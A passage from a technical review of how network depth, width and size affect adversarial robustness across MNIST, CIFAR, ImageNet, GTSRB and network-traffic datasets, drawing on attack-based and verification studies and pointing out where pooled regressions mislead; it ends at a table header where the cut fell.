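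Parameter count and dataset are also not fully crossed in this experiment. Borji tested the same designs on every dataset, but a design has more parameters when the images are larger, because more values enter the first fully connected layer. Going by his published code, the smallest network in his first family has about 11,300 parameters for a 28 by 28 greyscale image and would have about 16,300 for a 32 by 32 colour image. CIFAR-10 networks would then be slightly larger on average and also much less accurate, which pulls a pooled slope on parameter count downwards. The size difference is small compared with the hundredfold range in parameter count, but even a small imbalance can reverse a pooled slope, so a pooled analysis would still need a dataset indicator.

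### Depth on network traffic and on digits

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, found that the slope for depth had opposite signs on two datasets. They trained five fully connected networks, with one to five hidden layers, on MNIST and on a dataset of network traffic. Each traffic record has 78 features, and the network classifies it as harmless or as part of an attack on a computer system. They then altered the inputs with the fast gradient sign method at several values of ε.

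The slopes below come from fitting a straight line to their five accuracies for each dataset and ε. The last column gives the slope from a regression on both datasets together.

| ε | Traffic, 1 and 5 hidden layers (%) | Slope on traffic | MNIST, 1 and 5 hidden layers (%) | Slope on MNIST | Shared slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 99.9, 98.2 | −0.34 | 76.4, 73.4 | −0.75 | −0.55 |
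| 0.06 | 99.9, 91.8 | −1.67 | 62.4, 63.2 | +0.09 | −0.79 |
| 0.08 | 98.6, 84.9 | −3.43 | 47.6, 53.5 | +1.53 | −0.95 |
| 0.10 | 93.9, 80.0 | −3.19 | 35.3, 45.1 | +2.72 | −0.24 |

At ε = 0.1, each extra layer is associated with a loss of about three points on traffic and a gain of nearly three on MNIST. The two effects cancel, as in the constructed example of opposite slopes above, so the shared slope is close to zero and would suggest that depth hardly matters. Adding a dataset indicator would not help.

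elShehaby and Matrawy draw a different contrast. They conclude that depth harms robustness on traffic and has little effect on images, and suggest that a network with 784 inputs is already so easy to attack that extra layers make no difference. Their own figures don't fit this very well. At ε = 0.1, accuracy on MNIST rises from 35.3% with one hidden layer to 50.1% with four, a change as large as the 14-point fall on traffic.

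Accuracy also understates the harm from added depth on the traffic data. About a fifth of the records are attacks, so a network that labels every record harmless still scores 80%. At ε = 0.1, the deepest network had fallen to this score and missed every attack, while the shallowest still caught 70% of them. The slope for the share of attacks caught is −16 percentage points per layer.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The attack takes only one step, and the deeper networks also have wider layers, with up to 512 units compared with 64 in the shallowest. Clean accuracy on MNIST is only 87 to 91%, low for this dataset, and the effect of chance is unknown because only one network is reported per depth. The scale of ε might explain why the slopes differ between the two datasets, since 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation for a traffic feature but roughly a tenth of the full range for a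 pixel. The widths can't explain the difference, because the hidden layers were the same on both datasets. The slope on MNIST also changes sign between ε = 0.04 and ε = 0.1.

### Capacity under adversarial training

Adversarial training takes more capacity than standard training, because the network also has to fit the altered images. Researchers long took this to mean that larger networks would be more robust. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 125 versions of a wide residual network. A residual network consists of blocks that add their input to their output. This one has three stages of blocks, and the 125 versions cover every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage.

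Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and networks of about 20 million differed by about 6 points. The position of the blocks mattered more than their number. The standard network has five blocks in each stage. Removing blocks from either of its first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. A single slope for total depth would therefore average a positive effect and a negative one, even within one dataset.

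Width behaved in much the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues got their best trade-off by making the last stage less than half as wide as before. They then scaled this design up and down while keeping its proportions, and size now had a consistent effect:

| Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 1.07 | 50.90 |
| 4.27 | 54.07 |
| 17.05 | 54.99 |
| 38.33 | 55.33 |
| 68.12 | 55.35 |

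Quadrupling the number of parameters added 3.2 points for the smallest networks in the table and 0.4 for the largest. Two studies with the same design and dataset could therefore report quite different slopes if one used small networks and the other large ones.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, ran a larger search on CIFAR-10, with 343 depth settings (networks of 16 to 70 layers) and 512 width settings. They found no substantial correlation between robustness and either depth or width, but with computation held fixed, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Robust accuracy peaked when blocks made up about 70% of the combined total of blocks and widening factors (which set the number of channels), and dropped quickly beyond that.

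These two results are compatible because they measure different effects. In the first search, deeper networks are also bigger. With computation fixed, the extra layers replace channels, so the coefficient measures the effect of trading width for depth. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already found a similar advantage for depth on CIFAR-10. A 46-layer network beat a wider 28-layer one that took about as long to train, by 0.96 points without extra training data and 0.66 with it. The depth coefficient from a pooled regression that also includes width is therefore not comparable to the one from a regression that also includes total computation.

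Both groups also tested their designs on CIFAR-100. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained ordinary wide residual networks with 36.5 to 267 million parameters. From the smallest network to the largest, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, rose by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. In their own family of networks, with 19 to 147 million parameters, the gains were 1.9 and 2.3 points. The effect of size is small and about the same on both datasets.

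Huang, Wang and colleagues got mixed results when they compared a standard network with one of nearly equal size that had a narrower last stage, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, with each network taken at its best checkpoint, the redesigned network was more accurate on both datasets with all three training methods that they used on both. Under the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, it was 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 but 0.3 to 0.7 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. With CW alone, the effect of architecture would appear to change sign with the dataset. The AutoAttack result is more believable. On CIFAR-100, these networks had 38 to 46% accuracy under CW but 24 to 29% under AutoAttack, so CW must have missed many perturbations that work.

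### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Most research on robust architectures uses CIFAR-10, whose small images may favour designs that don't suit larger photographs. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, searched on ImageNet instead and then tested the result on both CIFAR datasets. They described the shape of a network with n stages by its width-depth ratio:

width-depth ratio = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ (Wᵢ / Dᵢ), with the sum running from stage 1 to stage n − 1

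Here Wᵢ is the number of channels in stage i and Dᵢ the number of blocks. The sum leaves out the last stage because earlier work, including that of Huang, Wang and colleagues, found that shrinking it improves robustness. Peng and colleagues sampled networks with three to six stages and trained them with a fast form of adversarial training. The most robust ones had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, while ResNet-50's is 32. Redistributing ResNet-50's blocks and channels to fit this range raised robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 from 30.6% to 33.9%, with almost no change in the number of parameters. The advantage of deep and narrow networks therefore carries over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

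The size of the benefit does not. Peng and colleagues combined the new proportions with three other changes, to the first layers, the residual blocks and the activation function (the non-linear step after each layer). They then compared the redesigned ResNet-50 with the original on three datasets, using the same adversarial training method and AutoAttack:

| Dataset | ε | Original (%) | Redesigned (%) | Gain (points) | Ratio |
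| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 49.97 | 50.94 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 23.78 | 24.99 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 34.96 | 44.14 | 9.18 | 1.26 |

The gain on ImageNet is much larger whether measured as a difference or a ratio, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap. Peng and colleagues searched for designs on ImageNet and picked this one because it did well there, which might explain the gap. The different values of ε may also contribute.

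The training method can matter as much as the dataset. For a 28-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the same redesign raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points with standard adversarial training but by only 0.3 with TRADES, a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy. This 3.2-point difference is far larger than the gap between the two CIFAR datasets in the table.

A squeeze-and-excitation block rescales a layer's channels using a compressed summary of all of them. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that adding these blocks in the usual way lowers robustness on CIFAR-10, but Peng and colleagues found that the blocks raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet by 2 points. Peng and colleagues think the difference comes from how strongly the block compresses its summary, since the CIFAR-10 study compressed by a factor of 16 and they used 4. Their own test undermines this explanation.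 They tried factors from 2 to 64, and the network did worse with the blocks than without them only at factors above 32, so a factor of 16 should not have done harm. The remaining possible explanations are the dataset and the training method, which also differed between the two studies.

A similar claim about activation functions looks weaker. Peng and colleagues contrast their ImageNet results with earlier work in which functions with learnable parameters did better on CIFAR-10. But in that earlier work, these functions improved results with a 28-layer wide residual network and worsened them with an 18-layer ResNet, so the direction of the effect varied with the architecture even within CIFAR-10.

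### Is it model size or training data?

The largest recent estimate of a size effect comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 existing image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The test images were ImageNet photographs, both unchanged and altered by attacks such as changing the colours, laying geometric masks over the picture, or rendering it artistically. These attacks need no access to the network's internals and have no limit ε on the size of the change, so a person can often see it.

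The outcome is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the change. The fitted line for model size is

attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

so ten times as many parameters go with a success rate 13.4 percentage points lower. A separate line for training data has a slope of −3.16 per tenfold increase. But large models usually have large training sets, and the correlation between the two in this sample is 0.59, so each slope could include some of the other's effect. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together:

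attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images)

In least squares, the slope for size alone differs from its slope in the joint fit by the joint slope for data multiplied by the rise in log data per unit of log size. This difference is −13.39 + 12.53 = −0.86, so the amount of training data accounts for only about 6% of the apparent effect of size. The corresponding difference for training data is −2.70, about 85% of its slope when fitted alone, so size accounts for most of the apparent effect of data.

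The regression has no term for architecture family, the quality of the training images or the training objective, and these could still matter. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that, among 18 ImageNet models, those in the same family had similar robustness despite differences in depth and size. AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, was the most robust, and a MobileNet with 1.5 million was more vulnerable on every measure. Within three of the families, deeper versions were only slightly more robust. Family can therefore be a confounder, as the dataset is in Simpson's paradox. If the robust families also happen to be the large ones, a regression across families exaggerates the effect of size.

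Some evidence in the 2025 sample holds family and data fixed. The four DINOv2 models were all trained on the same 142 million selected images and range from 23 million to 1.14 billion parameters. Zimmerli and colleagues report that robustness rose with size in this family too, and the largest model had the lowest attack success rate of all 36, at 10.3%. So size probably does help against this kind of attack. It is hard to guess how much of the 13.4 points would remain after adding a term for each family, and since all the test images are versions of ImageNet, the estimate can't show whether the slope would be the same on MNIST or GTSRB.

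The figure also doesn't apply to small perturbations. In the CIFAR results of Huang, Lu and colleagues, a tenfold increase in parameters corresponds to a gain of roughly 1 to 2.5 points in robust accuracy. The two estimates differ in dataset, training, attack and definition of the outcome, so the gap between them isn't evidence that the effect of model size depends on the dataset.

### Conflicting results on a single dataset

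If two studies of the same dataset disagree, something other than the dataset must explain the difference. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) trained networks on MNIST with a method that makes their robustness easier to prove. With ε = 0.1, robust error, the share of test images not proved safe, fell from 5.28% for the shallowest of three networks to 4.20% for the deepest. Increasing width eightfold lowered robust error from 6.51% to 4.79%, but at sixteen times the original width it rose to 5.27%.

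*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) found the opposite effect of depth on MNIST. Adding layers lowered the share of images proved safe, while adding width raised it. The paper limited the overall length of the perturbation to 1, not the change to each pixel, and used interval bound propagation, a proof method that passes a range of possible values through each layer in turn. These ranges tend to widen at each layer unless training keeps them tight, so the proved share can fall with depth even if the networks' true robustness doesn't. This may explain much of the conflict.

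The disagreement on CIFAR-10 may arise because the studies tested different ranges of depth. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that adding layers made networks significantly more robust, especially going from one layer to two, while the number of feature maps (the channels of a convolutional layer) had almost no effect. It also suggests that adding layers to an already deep network makes only a moderate difference. The later search by Huang, Lu and colleagues began at 16 layers and found no clear trend with depth, as would be expected if most of the benefit comes from the first few layers.

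Chance can also produce conflicting results. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports on ten copies of a four-layer residual network, trained on MNIST with different random seeds. The researchers stopped training each copy when its clean accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to prove its robustness on 100 images. The paper describes the variation in results as extreme. The copies had ordinary training, and networks trained for provable robustness may vary less. Still, a one-point difference between two depths is weak evidence that depth matters if each depth had a single run.

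### Why the sign might change

Theory gives some reasons to expect effects in both directions. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A network with a small constant reacts weakly to perturbations. For a fully connected network with n layers and random weights, Huang, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on its expected value:

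L ≤ Π (√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) × σⱼ, with the product running from layer 1 to layer n

Here hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the standard deviation of its weights. Between two layers of equal width h, the factor is 2√h × σ. If σ stays fixed, a wider network has larger factors and therefore a higher bound. The bound grows exponentially with depth as long as the factors exceed 1.

Researchers usually give wider layers smaller starting weights. Suppose σ = c/√h, with c constant. Each such layer then multiplies the bound by 2c, whatever its width, so the choice of c determines whether an extra layer raises the bound (c above ½) or lowers it (c below ½). In the 2024 MNIST experiments, larger initial weights likewise gave larger Lipschitz constants and less robustness. But this is only an upper bound, and it applies to random weights, which training changes. Adversarial training also needs capacity to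 fit the data, so a smaller Lipschitz constant doesn't always mean higher robust accuracy.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed a fuller theory in *Robustness in deep learning*. In this theory, width improves robustness in over-parameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, and harms it in under-parameterised ones. Whether depth helps or harms robustness depends on the starting weights and on the training regime, which includes how far the weights move from their starting values.

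This might explain why the effect of an architecture differs between datasets. A network with a million parameters could be over-parameterised for MNIST and under-parameterised for a harder dataset with about as many images. Widening it would then help on MNIST and do harm on the other dataset, and a regression on the pooled data would average the two effects. None of the experiments described here directly tests this inference from the theory. Borji's results count slightly against it, because larger versions of his networks did better on all three datasets, even though the smallest had fewer parameters than MNIST has training images. However, his measure includes clean accuracy, and his networks differed in more than width.

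### Differences in slope and differences in method

The main experiments differ so much in design that their disagreements are hard to read without the conditions beside them.

| Work | Datasets | Training | Networks compared | Change in robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borji | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 10,000 to 1 million parameters | Upward on all three, then level |
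| elShehaby and Matrawy | MNIST, network traffic | Standard | 1 to 5 hidden layers | +2.7 and −3.2 points a layer at ε = 0.1 |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 1 to 68 million parameters, fixed proportions | +4.5 points in all |
| Huang, Lu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 37 to 267 million parameters | +1.1 and +0.9 points in all |
| Peng and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Adversarial | Two designs of about 26 million parameters | +1.0, +1.2 and +9.2 points |
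| Zimmerli and colleagues | ImageNet and variants | Mixed | 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters | Attack success 13.4 points lower per tenfold increase |

To show that the slope itself depends on the dataset, an experiment has to keep the networks, training and attack the same. The best evidence is still the saturation experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which the effect of width changed sign although only the pixel values differed. The opposite depth slopes on traffic and MNIST are larger, but they are less reliable evidence because they rest on one weak attack and on an ε that means something different for each dataset. Peng and colleagues' comparison supports a difference in the size of an effect but not its direction, and part of that difference may come from choosing the design on ImageNet.

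The conflicting results on depth are all from MNIST, so they can't reflect a difference between datasets and probably come from the training and proof methods. The apparent reversal between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under CW probably comes from the attack. Much of the disagreement about whether capacity helps on CIFAR-10 arises because studies cover different size ranges, and because some add blocks wherever they fit while others keep a network's proportions. The squeeze-and-excitation reversal will remain unexplained until someone trains the same networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the same method and compression factor.

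## 6,466 architectures tested on the same three datasets

Most of the experiments described so far differ in training and attack as well as in dataset, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) used the same attacks against 6,466 architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains photographs from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Their results cover all 19,398 combinations of architecture and dataset.

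### One outer structure, many cells

The networks come from *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), a collection built for research on neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. Testing such a program normally requires training many networks, so Dong and Yang trained every network in the collection in advance and released the results and the trained weights.

All the networks have the same outer structure. A convolution turns the image into 16 channels, which then pass through three stages of five cells each. The stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, and a fixed block between stages halves the image's height and width. Only the cell varies between networks, and each network uses the same cell in all 15 positions.

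A cell has four nodes and six connections, one for each pair of nodes. Each connection performs one of five operations: a 3 by 3 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution, average pooling (which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood), a skip connection (which passes values on unchanged), or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Many are equivalent, for example when they differ only in an operation whose output is never used, which leaves 6,466 distinct cells.

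Dong and Yang trained the networks for 200 epochs with the same optimizer, learning rates and batch size on every dataset. Only the random cropping of the training images differed, because image size differs between the datasets. They did not use adversarial training.

### Attacks, limits and corruptions

Jung and colleagues used four attacks. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) lists the attacks' settings. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps and keeps the total change within ε. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size and takes 100 steps. The Square attack uses only the network's outputs and tries up to 5,000 changes to the image.

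They ran FGSM at ten values of ε from 0.1/255 to 8/255, and each of the other three attacks at seven values in the same range, which gives 31 measurements of robust accuracy per network on each dataset. The smaller values are useful because undefended networks often have little accuracy left at 8/255, the usual value for CIFAR-10.

The data also cover corruptions, which are changes such as noise, blur and fog that are not designed to fool the network. The corrupted version of CIFAR-10 has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Jung and colleagues tested corruptions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on ImageNet16-120. The corruption results are still crossed, because every architecture has results for the same two datasets.

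### Equal size, unequal robustness

Among networks with the same number of parameters, Jung and colleagues found that average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%.

Networks with the same parameter count must also contain the same number of each kind of convolution, which makes this comparison stricter than it looks. Summed over the 15 cells, each 3 by 3 convolution adds about 242,000 parameters, each 1 by 1 convolution adds about 27,000, and the other three operations add none. It would take nine 1 by 1 convolutions to match the parameters of one 3 by 3 convolution, but a cell has room for only six operations. Apart from any chance variation in training, the gap of 21 points must therefore come from where the convolutions sit and what fills the remaining connections.

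A regression of robustness on parameter count would leave all of that variation unexplained.

### Do the rankings agree between datasets?

The most direct evidence comes from *Robust NAS under adversarial training* by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024). They retrained all 6,466 architectures on the same three datasets with adversarial training, using three random seeds for each architecture on each dataset, or about 58,000 networks in total. They then ranked the architectures by average robust accuracy on each dataset. They report a high correlation between the rankings, based on a chart, but don't give a coefficient. They suggest that designers could search for a robust architecture on a small dataset and use it on a larger one.

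A high correlation over the whole collection is a fairly weak result, because it can come from bad networks that are bad everywhere. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a network's ranks on two datasets and n is the number of networks. Suppose ten networks have the same ranks on both datasets, except that the top three are in reverse order. Then Σd² = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/990 = 0.95. The correlation is close to perfect although the best network on one dataset is only third on the other.

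Clean accuracy shows a similar pattern. *NATS-Bench* (2020), an extension of the collection, reports that the rank correlation between datasets falls sharply when only the best architectures are included. The choice among these architectures may make little practical difference, at least on CIFAR-10, because their robust accuracies seem to be close. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly ran a random search over 150 architectures, the ones it picked averaged 47.1% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 48.2% for the architecture with the best average robust accuracy.

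The relation between design and robustness can also differ across datasets even when the rankings agree. Lukasik and colleagues tried to predict each architecture's accuracy from 15 scores that can be computed without training the network. The scores include the parameter count and several measures of how an untrained network responds to a batch of images. For each dataset, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain, at ε = 1/255.

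| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Clean accuracy is easy to predict on all three datasets. Among the attacks, accuracy under FGSM is the easiest to predict on CIFAR-10 and the hardest on ImageNet16-120. Accuracy under PGD and APGD is the hardest to predict on CIFAR-10 and the easiest on ImageNet16-120. The datasets differ even more when predictions use a single score. The jacov score, which measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images, was the most useful for predicting accuracy under PGD on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120. Used alone, it had an R² of 0.58 on ImageNet16-120 but −0.31 on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing the average for every network.

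This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same design features affect robustness differently on different datasets. R² depends on how much accuracy varies, and a limit of 1/255 may be more severe on one dataset than on another. Scores such as jacov also use images from the dataset, so the same architecture has a different score on each. Since a random forest doesn't produce a slope, the results can't show whether any effect changes sign.

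*InTrain* (2026) also compares results across datasets on the same collection, but for clean accuracy. It finds that most scores of this kind predict better on some datasets than on others. Its own score is an exception, with rank correlations between 0.857 and 0.861.

### Other limits, attacks and training methods

Changing ε makes little difference to the order of clearly different networks until accuracy gets close to zero. Wu and colleagues grouped their adversarially trained networks by how many of the cell's six connections do nothing, then attacked the most robust network in each group with PGD. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent:

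| Empty connections | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.2 | 48.3 | 17.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 68.7 | 48.0 | 17.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 67.8 | 47.1 | 17.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 64.7 | 44.4 | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 13.9 | 1.9 |

The network with four empty connections ranks last by a wide margin at 3/255 and first at 32/255. A researcher who used only the largest limit would conclude that sparse cells are more robust. The choice of attack may partly explain this reversal. This was the only network of the five on which the Square attack found more errors than PGD at 3/255, so PGD was missing some perturbations that cause errors.

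The training method affects the rankings much more. Wu and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 rankings with those of Jung and colleagues, whose networks had standard rather than adversarial training. The two sets of rankings correlate at only 0.382 for accuracy under PGD at 8/255, but at 0.931 for FGSM at the same limit. The choice of attack also changes the rankings under standard training, where the FGSM and PGD rankings correlate at 0.487, but it makes almost no difference under adversarial training, where they correlate at 0.998.

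The likely reason is again the floor. If PGD at 8/255 leaves undefended networks with almost no accuracy, their order is mostly noise. Clean accuracy after standard training is a far better guide to robust accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.970. Someone choosing an architecture to train adversarially would therefore do better to look at clean accuracy than at the undefended network's accuracy under PGD.

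The sign of the correlation can depend on the kind of robustness measured. Among the adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack correlates at 0.9 or more with accuracy under 14 of the 15 corruptions at their highest severity. For the other, a change in contrast, the correlation is about −0.57 at 8/255. Wu and colleagues note that the networks perform poorly under severe contrast changes, so this correlation, too, may reflect differences among networks that have nearly all failed. Averaging accuracy over all 15 corruptions would hide the negative correlation.

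### What the crossed design protects against

Suppose a researcher regresses robust accuracy on the number of 3 by 3 convolutions in the cell, using all 19,398 results. Since each architecture appears once on each dataset, the average number of convolutions is the same on all three, so differences in baseline accuracy between the datasets can't reverse the pooled slope.

The spread in the number of convolutions is also the same on each dataset, so the pooled slope is the plain average of the three within-dataset slopes. No dataset can dominate the pooled slope by having networks that cover a wider range, as MNIST did in one of the constructed examples.

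The protection is slightly weaker for parameter count. The final layer needs 65 parameters for each class, so the same architecture has 5,850 more parameters on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and 7,150 more on ImageNet16-120. If robust accuracy were 20 points higher on CIFAR-10 than on the other two, this difference would lower the pooled slope by roughly 0.1 points per 242,000 parameters, the size of one 3 by 3 convolution. This bias is negligible unless the real effect is tiny, and adding a dataset indicator to the regression removes it.

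Testing every architecture on all three datasets doesn't stop the effect from differing between them, and opposite effects would still cancel in the pooled slope. But with 6,466 architectures on each dataset, a researcher can estimate three separate slopes quite precisely, so there is little reason to report only the average.

### Three similar datasets and one fixed width

Testing more architectures makes the estimates for these three datasets more precise, but it doesn't establish whether they apply to other datasets. All three consist of small colour photographs, mostly of animals and everyday objects. None contains digits or traffic signs, and none has the nearly black and white pixels of MNIST. In the saturation experiment by Ding and colleagues, that property alone reversed the effect of width, so agreement between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is weak evidence that a result will hold on MNIST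 or GTSRB.

If an effect differs between the three datasets, researchers can't tell why from this design. ImageNet16-120 has smaller images than CIFAR-10, 12 times as many classes and about three times as many training images, and any of these differences could be responsible.

The collection also provides little information about the design choices that robustness studies most often examine. It can't be used to estimate a slope for width, because every network has 16, 32 and 64 channels in its three stages. The number of cells, which would be the natural measure of depth, is also fixed at 15. Depth varies only within the cells, where the longest path can contain from zero to three convolutions, for a total of up to 45 layers. But adding a convolution to the path also adds parameters or changes the pattern of connections, so its coefficient would mix several effects.

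NATS-Bench adds a second set of networks that vary in size instead of cell layout. *GreenFactory* (2025), which uses the benchmark to predict accuracy, reports that this set contains 32,768 networks trained on the same three datasets. NATS-Bench describes their ranking as quite different from that of the cell designs, so the agreement between datasets that Wu and colleagues found for cells may not hold for width. Those results concern clean accuracy, and a crossed test of width and robustness would require attacking these networks as well.

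## Verified robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

The NAS-Bench-201 results don't cover MNIST or GTSRB, and they come from attacks, which can miss perturbations that cause misclassification. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used verifiers on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and reported results for each dataset separately.

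### Finding a critical ε

A verifier checks one image at one ε at a time. If it proves an image safe at 0.05, the image is also safe at every smaller ε, and if it finds a misclassified version within 0.10, that version also lies within every larger ε. Binary search can therefore find the critical ε by repeatedly running the verifier at the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that the result rules out.

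For MNIST, Bosman and colleagues used a grid of 200 ε values, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If an image has a true critical ε of 0.068, the search finds misclassified versions at 0.199 and 0.099, a proof of robustness at 0.049, a misclassified version at 0.073, proofs at 0.061 and 0.067, and a misclassified version at 0.069. It then records 0.067, the largest value with a proof.

Some queries run out of time or memory. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran two queries at once on MNIST, so that a slow one didn't delay the search. This cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds. If the queries at 0.069 and 0.071 in the example both end without an answer, the search still records 0.067, but the smallest ε known to allow a misclassification is now 0.073. The difference, 0.006, is the verification gap. The recorded value is a lower bound on the critical ε, and the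 bound is loose when the gap is large.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers near the true critical ε. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five verifiers on cases with known answers. Several wrongly reported a misclassification when ε was 99.9% of the critical value. At a critical ε of 0.067, that is an error of less than 0.0001, far below the grid step. They also found a bug that made one popular verifier declare non-robust cases robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

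### What a distribution adds to robust accuracy

Given each image's critical ε, a researcher can calculate robust accuracy at any limit by counting the images whose critical ε is at least that limit. Bosman and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies before any change, so their figures are percentages of the correctly classified images.

Among 12 MNIST networks with standard training, a three-layer network was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images at ε = 0.012, and a wider four-layer network on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. If a study tested only one of these values, its choice of ε would determine which network appeared more robust, even within one dataset.

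The critical ε values also show whether the same images are difficult for different networks. For pairs of the 12 networks, the rank correlation between these values averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. In one pair it was only 0.13 on test images, so an image may keep its classification under large changes on one network but lose it under small changes on another. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) found much larger critical ε values for valid MNIST digits than for adversarial images, and proposed rejecting inputs with small values.

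### Different networks and settings for each dataset

Bosman and colleagues then compared standard training with two kinds of adversarial training, one using FGSM and the other PGD. These are the settings for the fully connected networks:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 3 and 4 layers | 7 layers | 6 and 7 layers |
| Verifier | BaB, on CPUs | α,β-CROWN, on GPUs | α,β-CROWN, on GPUs |
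| Grid of ε | 0.001 to 0.399, steps of 0.002 | 0 to 0.4, steps of 1/255 | 0 to 0.4, steps of 1/255 |
| ε in FGSM training | 0.2 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ε in PGD training | 0.3 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Test images | First 100 | 100 at random | 100 at random, spread over the classes |

The training limits follow the usual conventions for each dataset, but the MNIST networks were trained against changes up to ten times as large as those for the other datasets. On MNIST, the limit also differs between FGSM and PGD, so comparing the two methods there partly means comparing limits. Both verifiers split a hard problem into smaller ones, but α,β-CROWN is stronger, and Bosman and colleagues switched to it because the networks for the other datasets were larger.

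MNIST has the shallowest networks and the largest critical ε values, and it shares no network depth with the other datasets. The same arrangement reversed the slope in the nine-network example. With standard training, mean critical ε on the MNIST test images rises from 0.027 with three layers to 0.068 with four. On GTSRB it is 0.008 with six layers and 0.007 with seven, and on CIFAR-10 it is 0.002 with seven. A line fitted to these five means has a slope of −0.011 per layer. Adding a dataset indicator changes the slope to +0.020, nearly all of it due to the increase on MNIST.

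Adding the other ten MNIST networks, which have three to nine layers, gives a pooled slope of +0.0004 and a slope of +0.0036 with the indicator. Pooling no longer reverses the sign, but it still shrinks the slope by about nine-tenths. None of these slopes isolates the effect of depth, because the networks also differ in width. In both the MNIST pair and the GTSRB pair, the deeper network is four times as wide.

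### Adversarial training and the shape of the distributions

The next table gives the test results for the fully connected networks. A search is interrupted if at least one query failed between the recorded critical ε and the smallest ε known to allow a misclassification. An image is unsolved if no query succeeded.

| Network | Training | Mean critical ε | Average gap | Interrupted (%) | Unsolved (%) | Passes log-normal test |
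| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
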